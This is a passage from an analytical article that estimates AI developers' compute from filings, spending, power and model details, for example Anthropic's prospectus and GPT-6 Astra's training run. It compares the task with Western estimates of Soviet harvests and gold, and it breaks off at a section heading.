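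An amended prospectus in November added the third quarter. Revenue was $16.956 billion (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and compute costs were 58 percent of revenue (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*), or about $9.8 billion. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also puts compute spending at nearly $10 billion for that quarter, and at $433 million for all of 2023.

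| Period | Compute spending (billions of dollars) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.43 | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 2.5 | Press |
| First half of 2025 | 2.3 | Prospectus |
| All of 2025 | 6.8 | Press |
| First quarter of 2026 | 3.3 | Prospectus, by subtraction |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 5.6 | Prospectus |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 9.8 | Amended prospectus |

The press figures are for cloud computing, while the prospectus counts "compute and infrastructure", which may include more than rented chips. Judging by Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, the press total for 2025 appears to rest on projections Anthropic made that December.

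Even so, the press total for 2025 fits the prospectus well. The prospectus figures for the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 imply a 2025 total between $4.7 billion and $9.0 billion, if quarterly spending never fell over that period. A steady-growth curve fitted to the same figures gives about $6.6 billion, within 3 percent of the press total.

The same curve gives a spending rate of $3.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, close to Epoch AI's $3.58 billion. At $1.95 an hour, the lower figure would reduce the compute estimate from 209,000 to about 199,000 H100-equivalents. This checks only the spending, not the hourly price, which is still a guess and could be wrong by more than 20 percent in either direction.

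The press figure of $2.5 billion for 2024 fits less well, because steady growth from $433 million in 2023 to the rate of early 2025 would put 2024 at about $1.7 billion. This is weak evidence against the press report, since a young company's spending can jump when a large contract starts. The discrepancy also makes little difference to the compute estimate, because this second curve still gives a rate of $3.2 billion a year at the end of 2024.

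The prospectus shows that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, slightly less than the roughly $6 billion it had reportedly planned. It also shows how quickly older figures go out of date. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion in 2026.

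### OpenAI's memo about Anthropic

OpenAI's memo to investors put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 75 percent of OpenAI's 1.9. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's.

The memo's figure is surprisingly high for what Anthropic spent, so OpenAI's motive to make its rival look small doesn't explain the conflict. Epoch AI suggests instead that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, that its chips may be cheaper or need more power for the same work, or that the two figures may come from different accounting methods.

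Late growth can account for only a small part of the gap. The curve through the prospectus figures implies that Anthropic was spending about $11.5 billion a year at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, it was spending about $24.5 billion a year by then, so Anthropic's spending rises from 42 to 47 percent of OpenAI's. Even if Anthropic had already reached its average rate for the first quarter of 2026, $13.4 billion a year, it would have been spending only 55 percent as much as OpenAI.

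Less efficient chips explain a little more of the gap between Anthropic's compute and OpenAI's. Over half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. In Epoch AI's central estimates, Anthropic had about 75 percent of OpenAI's power but 68 percent of its compute.

| Measure | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Cloud spending during 2025 | 42% |
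| Spending rate at the end of 2025 | About 47% |
| Compute at the end of 2025 | 68% |
| Electric power at the end of 2025 | About 75% |

Anthropic's spending comes to 47 percent of OpenAI's, but its compute comes to 68 percent. For both figures to be right, Anthropic would have to have paid roughly 30 percent less than OpenAI per H100-equivalent, about $1.10 an hour compared with about $1.60.

Such a difference is plausible. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPU v7 costs 44 percent less per hour than a GB200 of similar speed, although a cloud customer also pays Google's profit margin. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a later deal in which investors are lending $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, which Anthropic will lease for five years. A gigawatt of Google's existing TPUs has the computing power of about a million H100s. Spread over five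 years, the cost of the equipment would be at most about 80 cents per H100-equivalent per hour, before interest, buildings and electricity.

Different accounting could also explain part of the puzzle, but one known difference makes it harder to explain. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to its models, which made up roughly 10 percent of its compute in 2025, whereas OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models. Without those chips, Anthropic's spending would be even less than 42 percent of OpenAI's.

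Satellite images partly support the memo. The 626 megawatts at New Carlisle are nearly half of the 1.4 gigawatts, and Epoch AI thinks a second Amazon site, in Mississippi, probably served Anthropic too. The two sites gave Anthropic an estimated 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and it was also renting many Nvidia and Google chips.

The two figures seem to conflict less once both are converted into compute. At ordinary 2025 contract prices of $1.30 to $1.60 an hour, $11.5 billion a year would pay for 820,000 to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Most of that range lies inside the 90% interval of the power estimate, which starts at 840,000. The central estimate of 1.19 million would be right only if Anthropic got its chips unusually cheaply, so the true figure may well be somewhat lower.

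### What SpaceX charges

SpaceX's prospectus gives the price of a particular contract, which can't be determined from Anthropic's expense totals. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centers, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to the passage Willison quotes.

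At $1.95 an hour, $15 billion a year would pay for about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic almost certainly got far fewer. It rented all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000, and an unspecified part of Colossus 2. In mid-2026, Epoch AI thought about 1.1 million of the 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the two sites were still available to SpaceX's own AI developers, which would leave Anthropic with around 300,000. The formula would then overestimate Anthropic's compute by a factor of nearly three.

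Google's deal with SpaceX helps explain why. From October 2026, Google was to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. If they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they have the computing power of about 280,000 H100s. That would make the price about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, roughly three times the usual 2025 contract price. At $4.50, Anthropic's monthly payment would cover about 380,000 H100-equivalents, or all of Colossus 1 plus 100,000 at Colossus 2.

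Anthropic's own filing also points to high prices for compute at short notice. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multiyear deals. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute that quarter, about half of its compute costs. The full SpaceX fee is $3.75 billion a quarter. If Anthropic counts the SpaceX contract, which has a 90-day exit, as short-term, the fee could be three-quarters of the $5.0 billion.

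Using one price for the whole bill could therefore cause a large error. Suppose that in the third quarter Anthropic paid $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent for its short-term compute and $1.10 for the rest. Neither price is public, but both are reasonable guesses from the deals above. The $5.0 billion for short-term compute would pay for about 510,000 H100-equivalents and the other $4.8 billion for about 2.0 million, for a total of 2.5 million. An analyst who applied $1.10 to the whole bill would get 4.1 million.

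The same problem affects estimates of growth. Anthropic's compute costs rose by about 75 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its compute probably grew by less, because much of the new spending went to expensive short-term capacity. Similarly, measuring Soviet grain imports in dollars in a year when wheat prices were rising would have overstated growth in the amount of grain imported.

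SpaceX's prospectus also gives rough limits on how much compute xAI rented from other companies. "Infrastructure and cloud computing" costs in SpaceX's AI business rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, but some of that was for equipment in its own data centers. Epoch AI thought $1 billion to $2 billion a year was a plausible cloud bill, which would rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100-equivalents at $2 per H100-hour. Even a large error in this estimate would have little effect on xAI's total, because the company had at least 554,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 and 2 by the end of 2025.

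### Money promised and money spent

The largest numbers in Anthropic's filings are for compute it has not yet received. According to Rijo, the amended prospectus lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. At its third-quarter spending rate, Anthropic would take almost 23 years to spend that much. An analyst who mistook the total for one year's spending and used a price of $1.95 per H100-hour would conclude that Anthropic had 52 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

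Commitments also differ in how firm they are. In September, *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus listed $518 billion of compute that it largely could not cancel. The first SpaceX agreement is much easier to leave. It would bring SpaceX nearly $45 billion if it ran its full term, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. By October, further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini.

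Commitments are more useful for forecasting. Five data centers under construction for Anthropic have a planned IT power of 1.43 gigawatts, about equal to the company's entire capacity at the end of 2025 as given in OpenAI's memo. Developers have borrowed $15.2 billion to build them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a twenty-year lease for another 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which the developer TeraWulf will deliver across 2027 and 2028. An estimate of current compute should exclude all of this capacity until the chips are running.

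One purchase can also show up in several companies' accounts. Anthropic has committed to lease the TPUs in the $34.5 billion deal, a separate company created for the deal owes the debt, and Broadcom guarantees up to $29 billion of it. An analyst who added these sums would count the same chips up to three times. Other deals barely appear in filings. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release, but capefearadvisors found no mention of it in CoreWeave's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

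An analyst with a complete list of a company's payments would still have to convert them into H100-equivalents and divide the total between training and other uses. For Anthropic, which runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, the conversion requires a price for each type of chip and each kind of contract. MiniMax and Z.ai reported their spending on compute for research and development separately, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute.

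## From a company's total compute to a single training run

A developer's total compute sets an upper limit on the size of its training runs. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If all of those chips had worked on one model for 100 days at 30 percent of their peak speed, they would have done about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. To do this, OpenAI would have had to shut down ChatGPT and stop all other research, so its real training runs must have been much smaller.

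The same problem arises with a single data center. Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center...* (2025) that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do around 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. That is about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Microsoft's customers could use that compute for one large model or dozens of smaller ones.

A company's training runs can shrink while its total compute grows. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5...* (2025) concludes that the final training run for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, released that February.

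The reason was a change in method. *Pre-training* teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and *post-training* then improves it at particular tasks, such as solving math problems. Developers had previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From late 2024, new post-training techniques let OpenAI get better results from a smaller model. An analyst who assumed that training runs grew in step with research spending would have wrongly predicted an increase.

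### Research, final runs and inference

The first step is to separate R&D compute from inference compute, which runs finished models for users. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference, so R&D made up almost three-quarters of the total. In 2025 its split was roughly even. That year Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training and, by Epoch AI's calculation, $2.7 billion on inference, so R&D made up about 60 percent.

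The $5 billion R&D total is uncertain. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the full research cost was $4 billion and the R&D total was $7 billion.

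R&D includes generating artificial training data as well as experiments and final training runs. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on each, but two stock market listings made an estimate possible.

### The MiniMax and Z.ai filings

MiniMax and Z.ai had published their total R&D compute spending and many details of their models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the model details to estimate what the final runs had cost, and compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

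| Company | Period of R&D spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

A company pays for training before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with models released about three months later. For MiniMax, that meant the models it released in 2025. They then converted each model's training compute into dollars:

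cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

*Utilization* is the share of a chip's peak calculating speed that a training run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu assumed that the companies used H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format, but slower memory and connections. They therefore assumed a fairly low utilization of 15 to 35 percent for most training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. To see how much these assumptions mattered, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values.

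The MiniMax share depends heavily on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax published too little about it for a good estimate, so Denain and Wu put its training cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That share is too low, because it leaves out Hailuo's final runs but still includes the money MiniMax spent on developing the models.

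Z.ai's share may be too high for a different reason. The company's R&D figure covers the computing services it bought from others but not the equipment it owns. OpenAI's share would fall to about 7 percent if its R&D total was $7 billion.

The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs. If final runs took 10 percent of the spending and achieved 30 percent utilization, while everything else achieved 15 percent, the final runs would account for about 18 percent of the FLOP.

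Denain and Wu thought that companies trailing the leaders might need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works, and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that idea, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's. Data from three companies, with such wide errors, can't settle the question, but they make it fairly likely that final runs take a minority of R&D spending at other developers too.

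### From research spending to FLOP

With a share for final runs, an analyst can turn R&D spending into training compute. For a company that spends $5 billion, of which 10 percent goes to final runs, the calculation is:

1. The final runs cost $500 million.
2. At $2 an hour, that pays for 250 million chip-hours, or 9 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
3. At 30 percent utilization, an H100 does about 2.97 × 10^14 FLOP per second.
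4. Multiplying the two gives about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP for all the final runs together.

The next table shows how the result changes with each input, in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Input | Range | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% to 22.6% | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Price per chip-hour | $3.00 to $1.50 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Utilization | 15% to 35% | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| All three together | As above | 0.9 | 9 |

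The last row is an extreme case because it assumes that all three errors are in the same direction. If they are independent, they will partly cancel, as the errors in the grain balance did. Combining them on a logarithmic scale then gives a range of about 1.4 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a fourfold spread instead of an elevenfold one.

For OpenAI in 2024, though, this calculation is circular. Epoch AI got the 9.6 percent by estimating the cost of OpenAI's models one by one, so converting that share back into FLOP mostly recovers the original estimates. The method adds information only when analysts apply the share to another company or year.

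Anthropic in 2025 is such a case. If 10 percent of its $4.1 billion went to final runs, the same price and utilization give 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's separate estimates for three models released in the first half of that year, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, add up to 2.3 × 10^26. The close match deserves limited weight because Anthropic released more models later in the year, so the true total should be higher, and because Epoch AI calls its figures for the two Claude 4 models speculative. Anthropic may also have paid much less than $2 an hour. At $1.10, the price that would reconcile its spending with its reported electric power, the calculation gives 4.0 × 10^26.

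Even an exact total would have to be divided among several models. OpenAI's final runs for 2024 included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and early reasoning models. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of their cost. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for its number of chips, training time and price implies a cost of about $390 million.

### Estimates from the model itself

Analysts who know something about a particular model can estimate its training compute without starting from the company's total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the guide to its database of AI models, describes three ways to do this.

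The most reliable way is to count the operations. A model's *parameters* are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and *tokens* are the pieces of text it learns from, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, so the total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

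training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta reported that Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If a model is trained on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count. Using the total instead could overestimate the compute several times over.

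When developers don't publish those numbers, analysts can start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Suppose a company trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 percent utilization typical for large runs, which would put the total between 3.5 and 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Utilization is usually the input developers leave out, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

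If the hardware is secret too, analysts can roughly estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. Models trained with more compute tend to do better on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would produce the score of the model in question. It repeats this for many benchmarks and takes the median estimate.

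Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen-2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure was 3.0 × 10^24. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was more than four times the true figure.

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence grades. The table shows what each grade means for a best estimate of 10^26 FLOP, using the definitions and examples in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data.

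| Grade | 90% interval | Range for an estimate of 10^26 | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | Number of chips and days in a technical paper |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10^25 to 10^27 | A detailed leak, or the size of a known data center |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 | Compute of models with similar abilities |

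Even with the best grade, the top of the range can be nine times the bottom. That range is wider than necessary for a model like Llama 3.1-405B, whose developer published every input to the formula. For a speculative estimate, the top is almost a thousand times the bottom.

### Two answers for GPT-4.5

These methods can produce very different estimates for the same model, as they did for GPT-4.5. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. It based the number of chips partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona. At 30 percent utilization, that amounts to between 0.9 and 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, with a middle value of about 2.0 × 10^26. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models, which used benchmark scores, gives only 0.64 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5.

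The benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. Many people found the model disappointing for its size, and a method that infers training compute from performance will underestimate it for models that use it poorly and overestimate it for unusually efficient ones. Because training methods improve every year, Epoch AI chose not to use benchmarks for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out after the models used to fit the curves.

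### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has not published the training compute of either GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, its flagship releases of April and September 2026. European law requires it to publish a summary of its training data. In the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI ticked "More than 10 trillion tokens" for the amount of text, the highest of three options. The summary does not give the number of parameters, so nobody can use it to estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. If the model processed at least 10 trillion tokens in training and used at least 167 billion parameters for each one, it needed more than 10^25 FLOP.

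According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips only for GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model tries tasks and learns from the results. Pre-training never reached that scale, although Nvidia and OpenAI had both said that GPT-5.5 was trained on the cluster. This affects estimates of training compute because chips spend much of reinforcement learning generating the model's attempts, which makes poor use of their calculating speed. Denain and Wu assumed a utilization of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning in one part of their article and 1 to 10 percent in another.

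OpenAI said that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia added that the chips were Grace Blackwells, the family that includes the GB200. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) correctly refers to 100,000 GPUs in its headline but to 100,000 server racks in its text. Each rack holds 72 chips, so that would be 7.2 million chips, with almost as much computing power as the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

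Nobody has said how long the run took. A GB200 has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format, so 100,000 of them working for 100 days at 30 percent utilization would do:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × (100 × 86,400) × 0.3 ≈ 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's range of 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5 and a utilization of 15 to 35 percent give a total between 2.9 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The true figure could be above or below that range. If OpenAI used 8-bit numbers, the chips could calculate about twice as fast. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from Epoch AI, implies about 5.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second for this kind of chip, which would raise the top of the range to 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. If the 100,000 chips did mostly reinforcement learning, as SemiAnalysis reported for GPT-5.5, a utilization of 5 percent over 90 days would give only about 10^26 FLOP.

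OpenAI said this was its largest run, so it must have been larger than GPT-4.5's, which helps rule out the lowest values. The statement also confirms Epoch AI's September 2025 forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The largest run for which Epoch AI lists a figure is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's run may well have been larger, but the ranges are too wide to be sure.

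Test scores can't narrow the range much. Epoch AI does not use them for reasoning models, which do extra computing while they answer, and nearly all the leading models of 2026 are reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9 percent on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. Near the top of the S-shaped curve relating scores to compute, a tiny difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. If the odds of a right answer rise in proportion to training compute, going from 50 to 51 percent takes 4 percent more compute, but going from 98 to 99 percent requires roughly doubling it.

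The answer would also depend heavily on the test used. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol scored 60.9.

### Legal thresholds and long-run trends

A tenfold range can leave it unclear whether a law applies to a model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains. Suppose an analyst's best estimate for a model is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a tenfold range from about 0.5 to 4.7 × 10^25. The model is probably above the threshold, but a regulator could not treat that as established.

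Each of Epoch AI's grades corresponds to a 90 percent interval, which normally leaves a 5 percent chance that the true value is below it. To be 95 percent sure that a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, an analyst therefore needs a best estimate of at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP if the grade is "confident", or 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP if it is "speculative".

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. It found another 22 that were probably below that threshold but that it could not rule out. Including Inflection-2.5 among the 33 was a judgment call. Inflection said the model had used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, just under the threshold. But Inflection-2.5 did better on benchmarks than Inflection-2, for which the company had disclosed 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI assumed the newer model had used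 at least as much.

A wide range of estimates can still show whether a model exceeds a regulatory threshold, as long as the whole range is on one side of it. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI converted that into 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range is nine times the bottom, but the whole range is above the European threshold. GPT-6 Astra also exceeds that threshold, even on the lowest assumptions given earlier. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, however, GPT-4.5 would be above it according to the middle hardware estimate and below it according to the benchmark estimate.

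The definition of training compute can matter as much as the measurement. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 partly on text that GPT-5.4 had written, and it said that other models had played a significant role in supervising GPT-6 Astra's training. A regulator has to decide whether the compute for that work counts toward the new model, and also what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, but some laws might count them separately.

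A tenfold range matters much less for long-run trends. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. At fivefold a year, compute grows by a factor of more than 15,000 in six years. If someone measured this growth from only two models, six years apart, and the newer model's figure could be about 3.2 times too high or too low (a tenfold range), the measured growth would be between 4.1- and 6.1-fold a year. With dozens of models, random errors largely cancel out and the trend becomes more certain.

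Errors in the estimates distort the growth rate only if their relative size changes over time. A constant percentage exaggeration in Soviet harvest figures, for example, would not have hidden a bad year. A growing error is a real possibility now that developers disclose less than they used to. If estimates were accurate in 2020 but had gradually fallen to half the true figure by 2026, true growth of fivefold a year would look like 4.5-fold.

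## Which assumptions of the Soviet method hold for AI compute

Outsiders could not see Soviet output, yet by combining indirect indicators they often came close to figures that emerged later. They cannot see AI training compute either, so similar work might bring them close to that too. This argument by analogy depends on five premises:

1. The accounts close, so analysts can place every unit inside or outside the boundary.
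2. Conversion ratios stay stable long enough for analysts to calibrate them.
3. The party under observation does not shape the indicator.
4. Errors eventually come to light, and analysts correct them.
5. The quantity that analysts estimate answers the question they want answered.

The Soviet case did not fully meet these conditions either. The fourth did not hold for gold for decades, which let the error in the estimated reserve grow to a factor of ten. The conditions therefore need to hold only as well for AI compute as they did for Soviet grain and gold.

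### Do the accounts close?

The Soviet Union had one government and one guarded border, so wheat in an Odessa granary was Soviet wheat, and no foreign company could use it from abroad. Ownership was still sometimes hard to determine, because gold that Moscow was holding for Spain looked the same in a refinery as gold from Siberia.

A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a customer in a third, so the country it counts toward depends on whether an analyst classifies chips by location, ownership or use.

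Even "use" has no clear boundary. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on chips that OpenAI doesn't control, but OpenAI shares in the revenue from those chips. Better measurement would not settle whether they belong in OpenAI's total.

The accounts do balance for the world as a whole. A few companies sell most AI chips, and two customers can't use the same chip time, so an analyst who assigns too much compute to one user has to assign too little to another.

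That limit is currently too loose to help much. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only about 20 to 30 percent of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, so an estimate for any one of them could double without exceeding the world total. The limit would become more useful if the leaders' share grew. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. After five years they have about 80 percent. An estimate that put their combined share at 80 percent could be too low by at most 20 percentage points, because the true share could not exceed 100 percent.

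This assumption is easier to meet for world AI compute than it was for Soviet grain, but harder for a single company. It is hardest to meet for China, where the largest unknown is how much computing power is rented offshore.

### Do conversion ratios stay stable?

Soviet farming changed slowly enough for analysts to learn from past harvests. The largest disagreement over how to convert bunker weight into usable grain changed a harvest estimate by only about 8 percent.

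A new generation of AI chips arrives every year or two. An analyst who used the H100's computing power per megawatt for a data center full of GB200s would underestimate its compute by 43 percent.

The H100-equivalent measures capacity better for some kinds of work than for others. Running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, depends on calculating speed, memory and how fast chips exchange data. Taking all three into account, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The number of agents that each H100-equivalent could run therefore rose by almost 80 percent.

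Prices can reverse direction. AI chips have historically delivered about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, but the hourly rental price of chips rose around 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May. An analyst who had expected rental prices to follow the usual trend for a full year would have overestimated how much computing a given cloud bill bought by about 70 percent.

AI analysts can get many of these ratios without help from the developer they are studying, whereas grain analysts had to rely on Soviet yield data, which included exaggerations. Nvidia publishes the speed and power needs of its chips, and thousands of customers would notice if the figures were badly wrong. Analysts can get a usable ratio for a new chip about as soon as the chip becomes available.

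Utilization, by contrast, affects a compute estimate the way the richness of the ore affected estimates for the Muruntau gold plant. Photographs don't show it, and operators rarely disclose it. It also changed as developers began to use more reinforcement learning. Estimating the number of AI chips is therefore easier than the Soviet case, but getting from that number to the size of a training run is harder.

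### Do developers shape the evidence?

When official Soviet claims were wrong, they were usually too high. Officials inflated harvests to protect their careers, and the last Soviet prime minister admitted that the government had misled lenders into thinking it was rich in gold. Analysts therefore knew to adjust official claims downward.

AI developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their compute. A large number can impress investors and recruits, which may be why Elon Musk announced a gigawatt at Colossus 2 when the site had cooling for about a third of that. A small number can impress them too, because it makes the engineers look brilliant. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) warns that many claims about how cheaply the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model are overstated. Legal thresholds give developers another reason to count their compute narrowly.

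Chinese companies that hold restricted American chips have the clearest motive to understate their computing power. In February 2026 a senior American official said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, possibly breaching export controls (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official also said Washington expected the company to remove technical signs that it had used them. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* adds that DeepSeek reportedly planned to claim publicly that it had used Huawei's chips.

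This allegation comes from a government with its own interest in the matter. If it is true, the false claim could cause a large error. An analyst who perfectly measured the power of a site full of Blackwells, but believed it held Huawei chips, would underestimate its compute by about 60 percent, judging by Epoch AI's figures for Horinger and Colossus 2.

Developers can also mislead without saying anything false, by publishing only flattering figures. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity for three year-ends, and the number roughly tripled each time. A company whose capacity had stalled would have had less reason to publish such figures. Outsiders may therefore know most about the developers with the best news. The Soviet government similarly published good harvests more readily than bad ones, until it stopped publishing harvest figures altogether.

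The best protection against deception is evidence that is expensive or legally risky to fake. Nobody is likely to buy hundreds of megawatts of cooling equipment just to mislead analysts studying satellite images, and executives who mislead investors in a prospectus can face legal penalties that Soviet ministers did not have to fear. For Colossus 2, the prospectus agreed fairly well with the satellite images but not with Musk's announcement.

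That protection works better against exaggeration than against concealment. A developer that wants to appear to have less computing power can rent chips through an intermediary or spread them over ordinary-looking buildings. Computing power is easier to estimate than Soviet output when the developer is an American company with audited accounts. For Chinese developers with restricted chips, it may be harder to estimate than Soviet gold, since Moscow had to bring its gold to a Western market to use it.

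### Do errors come to light?

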